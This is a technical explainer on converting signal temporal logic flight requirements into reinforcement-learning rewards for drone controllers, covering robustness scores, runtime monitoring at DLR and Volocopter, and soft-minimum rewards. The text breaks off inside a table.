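# Turning signal temporal logic mission requirements into rewards for learned flight controllers

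## Flight requirements, signal temporal logic and reinforcement learning

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for stating what measured quantities must do over time. It can express a flight requirement such as "stay above 10 metres throughout" or "reach the waypoint within a minute" as a formula that a computer can check against a record of the flight. The formula also yields a number, called the robustness, that measures by how much the flight met or missed the requirement. Engineers first used such formulas to test systems, and researchers now also use them to train flight controllers by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward.

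A signal temporal logic (STL) requirement does not convert directly into a reward, because standard STL robustness takes minimums and maximums over a flight, while a reinforcement learner maximises a sum of rewards. The way aircraft divide up the work of control also contributes to the difficulty.

### The layers of flight control

A quadcopter steers only by changing the speeds of its four rotors. To fly forward it has to tilt, and to tilt it has to rotate by spinning some rotors faster than others. Autopilots divide control into similar steps. PX4's *Controller Diagrams*, from the documentation of a widely used open-source autopilot, shows a stack of controllers, each setting a target for the one below. The position controller turns the distance from a target position into a commanded velocity. The velocity controller turns the error in velocity into a commanded acceleration, which the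 software converts into a total thrust and an attitude (the aircraft's orientation in roll, pitch and yaw). The attitude controller then commands rates of rotation, the rate controller calculates the turning effort needed to reach them, and control allocation divides that effort among the motors. The mission, with its waypoints, forbidden areas and times, is specified above all these controllers.

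*Reinforcement Learning with Formal Performance Metrics for Quadcopter Attitude Control* (Bernini, Bessa and colleagues, 2021) describes how the lowest control step calculates motor commands for the Crazyflie 2.0, a 28-gram research quadcopter. Each motor receives the thrust command plus or minus a share of the roll, pitch and yaw commands. A pitch command adds half its value to motors 2 and 3 and subtracts the same amount from motors 1 and 4, so the aircraft pitches while its total thrust stays roughly constant.

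The lower layers have to run faster than the upper ones. In the simulator behind *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025), the upper controller issues thrust and rotation-rate commands 50 times a second, and a PID controller tracks them 500 times a second. (PID stands for proportional, integral and derivative: the controller corrects according to the present error, its accumulated total and its rate of change.)

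An aeroplane has a throttle and movable surfaces in place of four rotors, and its height and speed are harder to control separately. Raising the nose gains height and loses speed, while opening the throttle tends to raise both. PX4 therefore uses the throttle to control the sum of kinetic and potential energy, and the pitch angle to control how that energy is divided between speed and height. Altitude and airspeed requirements can conflict, because both depend on the same two commands.

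A policy is the trained function, usually a neural network, that maps what the controller observes to what it commands, and it can take over at almost any of these layers. *A Benchmark Comparison of Learned Control Policies for Agile Quadrotor Flight* (2022) sorts learned policies by their output: velocities or waypoints, total thrust with rotation rates, or the thrust of each rotor. *Learning to Fly in Seconds* (Eschmann, Albani and Loianno, 2023) goes one step lower, to motor-speed commands, and explains why learning gets harder at lower layers. Up to five successive integrations separate a motor command from the position it changes. Each lower layer also makes the policy depend on more physical constants that a simulator may have slightly wrong, such as inertia, the thrust curve of the rotors and the lag of the motors. On the Crazyflie, the motor lag has a time constant of about 0.15 seconds,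 much longer than the interval between commands.

Working systems exist at several of these levels. In *Adaptive Outer-Loop Control of Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the policy runs on a computer off the vehicle and sends thrust and rotation rates to a real Crazyflie, whose onboard PID controllers turn them into motor commands. Eschmann and colleagues trained a policy for 18 seconds on a laptop, then used it to set the motor speeds of a real Crazyflie. In *A Neural Network Mode for PX4 on Embedded Flight Controllers*, Hegre, Rehberg and colleagues (2025) replaced PX4's entire stack, from position target to motor speeds, with one network. In *HoLoArm* (2026), a learned policy also drives the motors directly, on a quadcopter with flexible arms whose motion is hard to model by hand. By contrast, in *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control*, Beirami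 and Islam (2026) let the policy set only the throttle of a simulated F-16.

The requirements that a policy can reasonably be expected to meet depend on which control layer it replaces. An engineer can reasonably require an attitude policy to limit overshoot, but can hardly require it to reach a waypoint by a deadline, because the layers above it determine where the aircraft goes.

### Formulas about time

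Oded Maler and Dejan Ničković introduced STL in 2004, along with a way to automatically generate monitors from its formulas. A monitor is a program that checks a recorded or ongoing flight against requirements. *Specification-Based Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Bartocci, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2018), a survey that Maler and Ničković co-wrote, describes STL as an extension of linear temporal logic, an older language for sequences of true-or-false events. STL adds continuous time and comparisons between real numbers, both of which are needed for flight records.

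The smallest formula is a predicate, a comparison such as $h > 10$ for an altitude $h$ in metres. The ordinary connectives "not", "and", "or" and "if … then" join predicates into larger formulas. Temporal operators then say when a formula has to hold:

- $G_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$ ("always", from "globally") holds at time $t$ if $\varphi$ holds at every moment from $t+a$ to $t+b$.
- $F_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$ ("eventually", from "finally") holds at time $t$ if $\varphi$ holds at one or more moments from $t+a$ to $t+b$.
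- $\varphi\;U_{[a,b]}\,\psi$ ("until") holds at time $t$ if $\psi$ holds at some moment from $t+a$ to $t+b$ and $\varphi$ holds up to that moment.

"Until" is the basic operator, and "eventually" and "always" can be defined from it. "Eventually $\varphi$" means "true until $\varphi$", and "always $\varphi$" means "never not $\varphi$".

The intervals count from the moment of evaluation, which matters once operators nest. Aksaray, Jones and colleagues (2016), in *Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, take a ten-minute patrol in which the vehicle must call at two regions, A and B, at least once in every three minutes, and write it as

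$$G_{[0,7]}\big(F_{[0,3]}\,A \;\wedge\; F_{[0,3]}\,B\big).$$

At every moment in the first seven minutes, the aircraft must be due to visit both A and B within the next three minutes. Swapping the operators changes the meaning. $F_{[0,T]}\,G_{[0,\tau]}\,A$ requires the aircraft to reach A by time $T$ and then stay there for a time $\tau$. An "if … then" inside an "always" expresses a trigger and its response, which is a common pattern. For example, $G_{[0,600]}\,(b < 20 \rightarrow F_{[0,60]}\, d < 5)$ requires that whenever the battery level $b$ is below 20 per cent in the first ten minutes, the aircraft's distance $d$ from home drops below 5 metres within the next minute.

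The horizon of a formula is the length of record needed to be sure of the verdict. Aksaray and colleagues compute it starting from the innermost parts of the formula. A predicate has horizon zero. An operator $G_{[a,b]}$ or $F_{[a,b]}$ adds $b$ to the horizon of whatever it encloses, and "and" and "or" take the longer of their two parts' horizons. The patrol formula has horizon $7 + 3 = 10$ minutes, and the battery formula has horizon $600 + 60 = 660$ seconds. Some verdicts come sooner, since one dip below 10 metres is enough to violate "always above 10 metres". In general, though, a monitor on board an aircraft can only give bounds on the answer until the horizon has passed.

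### Robustness

Two flights can pass the same test by quite different margins. Fainekos and Pappas (2009) illustrate this in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* with the rule that a signal which drops below −10 must rise above 10 within two time units. They plot two signals that satisfy the rule, one by a wide margin and the other so narrowly that a little added noise makes it fail. They therefore define robustness as the size of the disturbance that a signal can absorb before the verdict changes.

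Finding that size directly would require searching all possible signals for the nearest one with the opposite verdict. A set of simple rules gives a usable estimate instead.

| Formula | Robustness at time $t$ |
|---|---|
| $h > c$ | $h(t) - c$ |
| $d < c$ | $c - d(t)$ |
| not $\varphi$ | the robustness of $\varphi$ with its sign reversed |
| $\varphi$ and $\psi$ | the smaller of the two values |
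| $\varphi$ or $\psi$ | the larger of the two values |
| $G_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$ | the smallest value of $\varphi$ from $t+a$ to $t+b$ |
| $F_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$ | the largest value of $\varphi$ from $t+a$ to $t+b$ |
| $\varphi\;U_{[a,b]}\,\psi$ | for each moment in the interval, the smaller of $\psi$ at that moment and the lowest $\varphi$ before it; then the largest of these |

For example, a drone might have to stay above 10 metres and come within 5 metres of a waypoint during a four-second period, sampled once per second. The formula is $G_{[0,4]}(h > 10) \wedge F_{[0,4]}(d < 5)$, where $h$ is the drone's height and $d$ is its distance from the waypoint, both in metres.

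| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude $h$ (m) | 14 | 12 | 11 | 9.5 | 12 |
| Margin $h - 10$ | 4 | 2 | 1 | −0.5 | 2 |
| Distance $d$ (m) | 20 | 12 | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| Margin $5 - d$ | −15 | −7 | −2 | 1 | −1 |

"Always above 10 metres" takes the smallest altitude margin, −0.5. "Eventually within 5 metres" takes the largest distance margin, +1. The conjunction takes the smaller of the two, −0.5, so the flight violates the specification by half a metre. Only one of the ten margins determines the score. The score would still be −0.5 if the drone had flown at 9.5 metres for all five samples, or if it had never come closer to the waypoint than 5.4 metres.

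A positive value guarantees that the formula holds, and a negative value guarantees that it fails. The size of the value is a tolerance, so the waypoint part of the example still passes if every distance reading shifts by less than 1 metre. The meaning of exactly zero depends on how the boundary is defined. *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) counts zero as success, whereas Aksaray and colleagues use strict inequalities, which make it a failure.

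"Until" has a similar ambiguity, which can change whether a flight satisfies the requirement. Suppose the drone must stay above 10 metres until it comes within 5 metres of the waypoint, and it arrives at second 3, when it has sunk to 9.5 metres. Under the rule in the table, the altitude condition applies only to the samples before arrival, and the robustness is +1. If the condition also covers the moment of arrival, the robustness is −0.5. Bartocci and colleagues note that both variants are in use, so anyone who writes "until" into a flight requirement has to specify which one they mean.

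Fainekos and Pappas prove that the rules give a conservative estimate of the true tolerance, but this estimate can be far too low. For example, the requirement "above 10 metres or not above 10 metres" can never fail, so its true tolerance is infinite, but at an altitude of 12 metres the rules return 2.

Mixed units can also distort the score. When one requirement is in metres and another in degrees, the minimum compares half a metre with three degrees as plain numbers, and whichever scale produces smaller numbers dominates. Bernini and colleagues call this mismatch of dimension and magnitude well known. One remedy is to divide each margin by a reference value, as Beirami and Islam do when they express airspeed error as a fraction of the commanded speed. The reference value then becomes part of the specification, even though it is not in the written requirement.

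Sampling can also miss a violation. With one reading a second, the altitude of a drone that climbs and sinks at no more than 3 metres per second can differ from the nearest reading by up to 1.5 metres. A sampled "always" score above 1.5 metres therefore guarantees that the altitude also stayed safe between readings, but a score of 0.5 metres does not. At 100 readings a second, the necessary margin shrinks to 1.5 centimetres. Fainekos and Pappas derive general conditions under which a verdict on the samples also holds for the continuous flight.

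### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning treats control as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, a reward function and a discount factor. For Eschmann and colleagues' quadcopter, the state is 17 numbers giving the position, orientation, linear and rotational velocity and the speeds of the four motors, and the action is a target speed for each motor. At every step the policy picks an action, the simulator computes the next state, and the learner receives a reward $r_t$. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action, not on how the aircraft reached that state.

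The learner looks for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the discounted sum of rewards

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \dots$$

with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Discounting has consequences for flight requirements. At $\gamma = 0.99$ a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 37 per cent of its face value, and at 50 commands a second those 100 steps last two seconds. A single reward for reaching a waypoint a minute away would count for practically nothing at the start of the flight.

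Eschmann and colleagues' reward, which is not based on a formal requirement, subtracts penalties for control effort and for squared errors in position, orientation and velocity, then adds a constant for every step the drone stays in the air. The designer has to include the constant because training flights end when the drone crashes or leaves a box around its target, so with penalties alone, crashing early would give the highest return. They also warn that the return is a poor measure of how well a policy flies, since it depends so heavily on how the designer wrote the reward, and they prefer to look at how long the flights last. An STL formula also measures performance independently of the reward, and in more detail than flight length does.

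Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common training algorithm in this field, flies a batch of trials with the current policy. It estimates whether each action led to more return than the policy usually gets from that state, then makes the better actions more likely. PPO limits how much the action probabilities can change in one update, because a large change based on one noisy batch can ruin a working policy.

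### The worst moment and the sum

PPO and similar algorithms maximise a sum of rewards, while robustness is the margin at a single moment. If the reward at each step is the margin at that step, a flight that violates the requirement can therefore earn more than one that satisfies it. The altitude margins of the five-sample flight add up to $4 + 2 + 1 - 0.5 + 2 = 8.5$. A flight that holds 11 metres throughout earns a margin of 1 each time, 5 in total. This steady flight has the higher robustness, +1 against −0.5, and is the only one of the two that satisfies the requirement. The first flight still earns more total reward, because its large margins at the start outweigh the dip at second 3.

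Summing the margins fails differently for "eventually". In the example, the distance margins sum to −24, although the drone reaches the waypoint. A drone at distances of 20, 11, 6, 5.5 and 5.5 metres scores −23 without ever getting within 5 metres. A learner rewarded with this sum would therefore prefer hovering just outside the waypoint to flying in and out again. Discounting at 0.9 or 0.99 changes neither preference. *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic using Differentiable Simulation* (2025) warns more generally that maximising a sum of intermediate robustness scores need not maximise the chance of satisfying the formula.

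A designer could instead give no reward during the flight and then give the robustness as a single reward at the end. Apart from discounting, the return then equals the score, but the learner gets no feedback until the horizon has passed, and the Markov property no longer holds. Aksaray and colleagues give the example of an agent at $x = 2$ that must exceed $x = 3$ at some point before a deadline. With one step left it should head straight for the goal, but with plenty of time it may do better to go elsewhere first, so the best action depends on the time left as well as the position. In the altitude example, it depends on the lowest point so far. Once the drone has dipped to 9.5 metres, its altitude score can only stay at −0.5 or get worse, and flying the remaining time at 9.6 metres does not lower it further. The learner cannot tell from the current altitude whether that dip has happened.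 Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, write that this dependence on history can destabilise learning or even make it diverge, particularly in methods that estimate a value for each state.

Even with a perfect way to score each flight, a few very good flights can outweigh many failures when the scores are averaged. Suppose one policy has a robustness of +0.5 on every flight, and another has +10 on one flight in five and −1 on the rest. The second has the higher average, 1.2, but violates the requirement on 80 per cent of flights. Bozkurt and colleagues therefore maximise the probability of satisfying the requirement rather than expected robustness, and keep average robustness as a secondary measure.

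The problem extends beyond temporal logic to any goal that depends on a minimum or maximum. *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (Nägele, Olle and colleagues, 2024) gives a two-step example. The first reward is randomly 1 or −1, the agent then chooses between two actions, and its score is the smaller of the two rewards. One action is a gamble that gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 otherwise. After a first reward of 1, the gamble is the right choice, with an expected score of 0.7. After a first reward of −1, the score cannot rise above −1, so the gamble can only lower it. An agent that maximizes the sum of its rewards would have no reason to treat the two cases differently.

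Nägele and colleagues also compared two speed penalties in a simulated lunar lander that has to touch down safely without ever going too fast. One set of PPO agents was penalized at each step for the square of their speed, and another for the single highest speed of the descent. The second set consistently found a better trade-off between landing reward and top speed. To apply the top-speed penalty step by step, they had to add the highest speed so far to the agent's observations.

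## Monitoring requirements on board: Volocopter and DLR aircraft

A monitor on a flying aircraft often cannot give a final verdict until the formula's horizon has passed. *Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2023) describes how a monitor can return "unknown" as well as "true" or "false" in the meantime. A monitor that uses robustness can give more information by returning a range of possible robustness values.

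### Bounds on an unfinished flight

Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic*, compute lower and upper bounds at every sample on the robustness that the complete flight could still have. The monitor uses the measured margin as both bounds for each sample that has arrived, and the smallest and largest possible margins for each sample still to come. It then applies the ordinary robustness rules to the lower and upper bounds, with "not" swapping the two and reversing their signs. The flight is certain to violate the formula once the upper bound is negative, and certain to satisfy it once the lower bound is positive.

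The five-sample flight from the previous section shows the bounds narrowing. The drone had to stay above 10 metres and come within 5 metres of a waypoint. Suppose it can fly between 0 and 120 metres high and is never more than 200 metres from the waypoint. An unknown altitude margin then lies between −10 and 110 metres, and an unknown distance margin between −195 and 5 metres.

| After second | Always above 10 m | Eventually within 5 m | Both together |
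|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 to 4 | −15 to 5 | −15 to 4 |
| 1 | −10 to 2 | −7 to 5 | −10 to 2 |
| 2 | −10 to 1 | −2 to 5 | −10 to 1 |
| 3 | −10 to −0.5 | 1 to 5 | −10 to −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |

At second 3, one second before the horizon, the monitor can decide both parts. The dip to 9.5 metres makes the "always" part false, and the arrival at the waypoint makes the "eventually" part true. The monitor generally has to wait for the last sample to reach the opposite verdicts, because a drone that has stayed high so far may still dip, and one that has not reached the waypoint may still get there.

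The −10 in the table comes from the safe but crude assumption that the drone could be on the ground a second later. If the drone sinks no faster than 3 metres per second, then from 11 metres at second 2 it cannot be lower than 5 metres at second 4, and the lower bound for "always" rises to −5. Knowing how the vehicle can move also lets the monitor reach some verdicts earlier. A drone 40 metres from its waypoint, with two seconds left and a top speed of 10 metres per second, is certain to miss the deadline. *Model Predictive Online Monitoring of Dynamical Systems for Nested Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) is part of a line of work that builds a model of the motion into the monitor.

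When a formula mentions the same quantity twice, the rules can give a wider range of scores than is actually possible, although Deshmukh and colleagues state that the range is exact. For a future sample of "above 10 metres or not above 10 metres", the rules give a lower bound of −10, but the robustness of that formula is never below zero. The bounds still contain the true score, so they can delay a verdict but can't make it wrong.

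### Sliding windows

Nested formulas need many of these scores at once. For the battery requirement $G_{[0,600]}\,(b < 20 \rightarrow F_{[0,60]}\, d < 5)$, the monitor has to find the largest distance margin over the next 60 seconds for every moment. At 100 samples a second, each window holds about 6,000 samples, so re-searching the whole window for every new sample would take about 600,000 comparisons a second.

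Deshmukh and colleagues adapt an algorithm by Daniel Lemire that avoids most of this work. To find a sliding minimum, the algorithm keeps a list of candidates. When a new sample arrives, it deletes every earlier candidate that is at least as large, because the new sample will stay in the window longer. It also deletes the oldest candidate once the window has moved past it. The first candidate left in the list is the minimum.

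Suppose the altitude margins are 4, 2, 1, −0.5 and 2, and the monitor tracks their minimum over a window of three samples. The list starts with 4, which is replaced by 2, then 1, then −0.5, because each new margin is smaller than the last. The final 2 is added after −0.5, since it may become the minimum when −0.5 leaves the window. A sliding maximum works the same way with the comparison reversed.

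Each sample enters the list once and leaves it once, so the average work per sample does not grow with the length of the window. Memory use can grow, because during a steady climb every altitude in the window remains a candidate for the minimum. A monitor that tracks lower and upper bounds needs a separate list for each. If the battery rule applies to a flight of unknown length, the monitor can keep only the lowest score from the settled part of the flight and the details of the last 60 seconds.

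Deshmukh and colleagues measured how monitoring affects the running time of simulations, which can stop early once the monitor reaches a verdict. For one overshoot requirement on a diesel engine model, the monitor ended 801 of 1,000 runs early and cut the total time from 33.4 to 26.2 hours. In a test where no run could end early, monitoring added less than 0.2 per cent. They also checked nine requirements on student programs for a robotics course and reported an overhead of under 1 per cent, though their figures show two exceptions, at roughly 2 and 10 per cent. For the requirement with the higher overhead, recomputing everything at each step took about 19,000 seconds, longer than the simulations themselves.

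### RTLola and STL

The monitors for Volocopter and for DLR, the German Aerospace Center, use a different language, RTLola, which computer scientists at Saarland University developed. In an RTLola specification, input streams carry measurements, output streams hold values computed from them, and triggers raise an alarm when a condition holds. *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which an output stream holds the average height over the last two minutes, updated once a second. A trigger gives a warning when the current height is too far from that average, which may mean a faulty sensor or a sudden drop.

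Schirmer, Torens and colleagues, in *A Hierarchy of Monitoring Properties for Autonomous Systems*, write one requirement in both temporal logic and RTLola. Within a second of a climb command, the altitude must have risen over three successive readings. In temporal logic this is $G\,(c > 0 \rightarrow F_{[0,1]}\, r)$, where $c$ is the climb command and $r$ means "the last three readings rose", which another program has to compute. The RTLola version computes $r$ from the altitude readings, starts a timer at the command and cancels it if the readings rise. This takes a few lines, whereas their handwritten equivalent takes about forty and needs a separate thread for the timer.

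RTLola can calculate averages, counts and integrals inside the specification, and it can combine sensors that report at different rates. It can also start a new copy of a check for every waypoint or approaching aircraft. STL has fewer constructs, but it automatically defines a robustness value for every formula. An RTLola trigger gives only an alarm, so an engineer who wants the margin has to define a stream for it.

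The memory a monitor needs on an aircraft must be known before take-off, which limits the computations engineers can use. An average takes little memory because the monitor can combine partial sums, but a median would require it to store every value in the window. Starting a new check for each waypoint also makes the memory requirement unpredictable unless the number of waypoints is limited. In either language, no monitor can determine whether "the aircraft always eventually returns to base" holds without a deadline, because after any finite flight the aircraft might still return.

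### What there is to monitor

Civil aviation standards divide an aircraft into three levels: items, such as a single sensor, systems that combine items, and the whole aircraft. Schirmer and colleagues add two levels for autonomous aircraft, the mission and the operation. The operation level covers the limits that every mission must stay within.

| Level | Example of a requirement |
|---|---|
| Item | The lidar (a laser range sensor) delivers a measurement every second |
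| System | The change in velocity over a second agrees with the accelerometer |
| Aircraft | The altimeter shows a response within a second of a climb command |
| Mission | The aircraft reaches waypoint A, then B, then G |
| Operation | The aircraft starts a safe landing within 30 seconds of an emergency helicopter entering the airspace |

The requirements at the two lowest levels mostly concern whether the data can be trusted. For example, the lidar must send data often enough. A flight controller cannot change how often the lidar sends data by flying differently, so a reward for meeting that requirement would teach it nothing. The requirements worth training on come mainly from the upper three levels.

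### The monitor on superARTIS

DLR built its monitor for superARTIS, a large unmanned research helicopter. The team connected it to the data logger, which already collected position sensor readings and the aircraft's estimate of its position, and had enough spare capacity to pass them on. The monitor ran on a separate field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can configure for one task. It shared no memory or processor time with the flight software, so it could not slow that software down.

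The team wrote three specifications. The first checks the GPS receiver on its own. For example, it warns if more than twelve readings in five seconds use fewer than nine satellites. The second compares GPS speeds with accelerometer data. The third covers the geofence, a virtual boundary around the permitted area, and raises an alarm when the line between two successive positions crosses one of the boundary's twelve sides.

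Each specification needed less than 600 bytes of memory and at most 2.1 watts of power, about a third of what a Raspberry Pi 4 draws under load. Logic was the scarcer resource, with each specification using roughly 50 to 70 per cent of the chip's basic logic elements.

Baumeister and colleagues tested the monitor by replaying recorded sensor data through the real control and logging software. On a reconnaissance flight, it detected all twelve crossings of the geofence. For another recording, the team had pushed an aircraft by hand across an enclosed yard, where reflected signals caused errors of up to 1.5 metres per second in the GPS speed. The monitor raised 113 alarms about the GPS data alone and 36 about disagreement between the GPS and the accelerometer. One fault can raise several alarms; a shortage of satellites, for example, sets off several checks together. The geofence check depends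 on the measured position, so a GPS error can cause a false alarm or hide a real crossing.

At the time of the 2020 paper, a flight test was scheduled but had not yet taken place. According to Schirmer's DLR report, *Specifying Monitors for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), the monitor has since flown on board superARTIS.

### Volocopter: one specification, many test stages

Volocopter, a German manufacturer of electric multi-rotor aircraft, worked with DLR and the CISPA research centre for three years to make monitors part of its development process. *Stream Runtime Monitoring on UAS* (2018), from earlier work at DLR, points out that a formal property, unlike a simple unit test, can be checked from simulation through to full flight tests. *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft* (2024), by Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, describes what integrating monitors at Volocopter required in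 practice.

A monitor at Volocopter first runs on log files, then with a simulated aircraft, then on the actual hardware and finally alongside a flight. The data arrives differently at each stage. Logs are text tables, for example, while flight tests use a custom network protocol. The team therefore used the same monitor throughout, generated from the specification, and put a translation layer on each side of it. The input layer checks that the source supplies every input the specification needs, then converts the data into those inputs. The output layer converts the monitor's verdicts into a form the receiving system can use.

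Baumeister and colleagues present this separation as their main lesson. The specifications stayed stable while the hardware and software around them changed often. Keeping them fixed also matters for safety, because any change to a specification after the log-file stage invalidates the evidence that it is correct. The later stages are still necessary because most timing problems do not show up in log files.

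The specifications covered several levels of the hierarchy:

- **Flight phases.** The monitor works out the current phase of flight from rotor speeds and other data. The readings arrive at different rates, so it averages each true-or-false condition over a second before combining them.
- **Remote control.** If the connection to the main controller fails, the system has to switch to the secondary one within 200 milliseconds. In STL this would be $G\,(\text{lost} \rightarrow F_{[0,0.2]}\,\text{switched})$. Volocopter used such checks to test a supplier's product against its contract.
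- **System checks.** These include battery level, voltage drops, limits on acceleration and disagreement between sensors before take-off.
- **Surrounding traffic.** Aircraft broadcast their positions by radio, and an attacker can fake these broadcasts. The monitor compares them with a second sensor.
- **Geofence.** Besides detecting a crossing, the monitor calculates the distance to each side of the fence and estimates the time until the aircraft would reach it.

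The flight tests used the VoloDrone, a cargo drone that carries up to 200 kilograms. The flight-phase and geofence monitors ran in the ground control station, not on the aircraft, and informed the remote pilot. Baumeister and colleagues suggest that a monitor could next trigger an automatic response, as happens in Beirami and Islam's F-16 simulations. The project is good evidence that formal monitors can fit into industrial development, but Baumeister and colleagues do not report how much computation the monitors needed or how many faults they found.

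### Later DLR tests, and errors in the specifications

Schirmer reports a flight test with a mission-level monitor. A drone had to visit ten waypoints in order, coming within 5 metres of each and taking no more than 30 seconds between them. It also had to stay within 10 metres of the planned path. The drone kept to the path until the waypoint mission ended, so a monitor for the path alone would have detected no violation during the mission. However, the drone reached waypoint 4 late and never came within 5 metres of waypoint 9.

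In another test, a hexacopter flew over mannequins and used a neural network to detect people in its camera images. A monitor accepted a detection only if the lidar had found an object in the same place within the last 200 milliseconds. Schirmer shows the monitor confirming two correct detections and rejecting a false one, but does not give error rates for the whole flight.

Schirmer's most useful warning for anyone who plans to train on a specification is that it may contain mistakes even after testing. Schirmer rechecked ten avionics specifications that their writers had tested on logs and simulations and considered correct. For each one, Schirmer wrote down what could be assumed about the inputs and what the outputs must then do. A program searched for inputs that met the assumptions but led to outputs that violated the requirements, and found errors in four of the ten.

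One specification was supposed to give warnings at 50, 25 and 10 per cent of remaining fuel, but it calculated the percentage of fuel already used. A full tank therefore counted as 0 per cent and set off the danger warning, while an empty one counted as 100 per cent. A pilot would notice this alarm at take-off, but a controller trained with a reward for keeping this "fuel level" high would learn to burn fuel.

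### From a verdict to a training signal

Schirmer and colleagues describe work at Toyota that uses robustness to search for simulated drives that break a safety requirement. The search needs only one robustness value per completed simulation. For example, if a higher cruising speed lowers the robustness of a safe-distance rule, the search tries an even higher speed.

Reinforcement learning usually needs a number at every step, calculated without knowledge of the future. An alarm is not enough, because it gives the same output whether the fence is 1 metre or 100 metres away. Volocopter's distance to the fence is such a number, but an engineer had to design it for that one requirement. Final robustness can be calculated for any STL formula, but only once the horizon has passed. Schirmer suggests a different approach, based on a method that finds the smallest change that would make a failed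 flight satisfy its specification. A learner could then use the repaired flight as an example of what it should have done.

The online bounds exist for every formula with a time limit and change during the flight, but they give poor guidance when used directly as rewards. In the five-sample flight, the upper bound for the two requirements together runs 4, 2, 1, −0.5, −0.5. It reflects only the altitude, so the drone's approach from 20 metres to 4 metres does not affect it. The lower bound stays at −10 from second 1 to second 3, a value set by the assumed altitude limits rather than the drone's behaviour. Like the final score, the upper bound cannot recover from the dip.

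## From a score for the whole flight to a reward at each step

In 2016, Aksaray and colleagues published one of the earliest methods for training a controller on an STL formula. Their method had to give the learner enough information about the past to choose well, and a reward after every action instead of one score at the end.

Their method uses Q-learning, a simple algorithm that keeps a table with one entry $Q(s,a)$ for every state $s$ and action $a$. The entry estimates the return from taking that action and acting as well as possible afterwards. When the action leads to state $s'$ and a reward $r$, the learner updates the entry:

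$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\,\big]$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the entry moves towards the new estimate. The policy then picks the action with the highest entry. The state $s$ must therefore include everything the policy has to take into account, and the reward $r$ must reflect what it has to achieve.

### Putting the recent past into the state

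In the patrol example, the drone must visit each of regions A and B at least once every three minutes. When it is halfway between them, it should fly to the one it visited longer ago, but its position does not show which one that is. Similarly, a drone that must reach a region and stay there for ten seconds needs to track how long it has been there.

Aksaray and colleagues solve this by replacing each state with the sequence of the last $\tau$ states. They consider formulas that consist of an outer "always" or "eventually" around an inner formula $\varphi$, and they make the sequence just long enough to evaluate $\varphi$:

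$$\tau = \left\lceil \frac{\text{horizon of } \varphi}{\Delta t} \right\rceil + 1$$

$\Delta t$ is the time step, and the brackets mean rounding up. The inner part of the patrol formula has a horizon of three minutes, so with one step per minute, $\tau$ is 4. If $\varphi$ contains no temporal operator, $\tau$ is 1 and the state is unchanged. After each action, the oldest state drops out of the sequence and the newest is added. The result is again a Markov decision process, called a $\tau$-MDP.

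The drawback is the size of the table, since $m$ original states can form up to $m^\tau$ sequences of length $\tau$. In one of the paper's experiments, an agent moves on a 4 by 4 grid and can stay put or step to any neighbouring cell, including diagonally. These movement limits allow only 676 of the $16^3 = 4{,}096$ conceivable sequences of length three, but the number still grows exponentially with length. The same grid has 4,624 possible sequences of length four and about 479 million of length ten.

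A neural network does not need a table, so it can take the whole sequence as its input. *Deep reinforcement learning under signal temporal logic constraints using Lagrangian relaxation* (2022) does this for systems with continuous states. The number of inputs then grows only in proportion to $\tau$, but it can still be large. At 50 steps a second, a one-minute window holds 3,001 states. If each state has 17 numbers, as in Eschmann and colleagues' quadcopter, the network has 51,017 inputs. In *Tractable Reinforcement Learning of Signal Temporal Logic Objectives*, Venkataraman, Aksaray and Seiler (2020) replace the history with a few counters, which serve a similar purpose to reward machines. *Synthesis of Temporally-Robust Policies for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks using Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which trains policies to tolerate shifts in timing, still uses the full history.

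The $\tau$-MDP leaves out the time remaining in the mission. Aksaray and colleagues explain that the best action can depend on this time, but their final policy uses only the recent states, so it chooses the same action for the same recent states whether it is early or late in the mission.

### Soft minimums and maximums

With the recent states available, the learner can compute the robustness of the inner formula at every step, which gives the values $x_1, \dots, x_n$. The robustness of the whole formula is their minimum if the outer operator is "always" and their maximum if it is "eventually". Aksaray and colleagues approximate both with sums of exponentials, to which the smallest value contributes most for "always" and the largest for "eventually".

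For any positive number $\beta$, the sum of the terms $e^{\beta x_i}$ is at least as large as its largest term and at most $n$ times that term. If $M$ is the largest of the values, taking logarithms and dividing by $\beta$ gives

$$M \le \frac{\log\big(e^{\beta x_1} + \dots + e^{\beta x_n}\big)}{\beta} \le M + \frac{\log n}{\beta}.$$

The expression in the middle is a soft maximum. Reversing the signs gives a soft minimum, $-\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum e^{-\beta x_i}$, which is at most $\frac{\log n}{\beta}$ below the true minimum. A larger $\beta$ makes both more accurate.

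The logarithm and the factor $1/\beta$ do not change which of two flights scores higher, so the learner can omit them. This leaves a sum with one term per step, so the reward at each step is $-e^{-\beta x_t}$ for "always" and $e^{\beta x_t}$ for "eventually".

Applied to the altitude margins of the five-sample flight, with $\beta = 1$, the "always" reward works out as follows:

| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
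|---|---|---|---|---|---|
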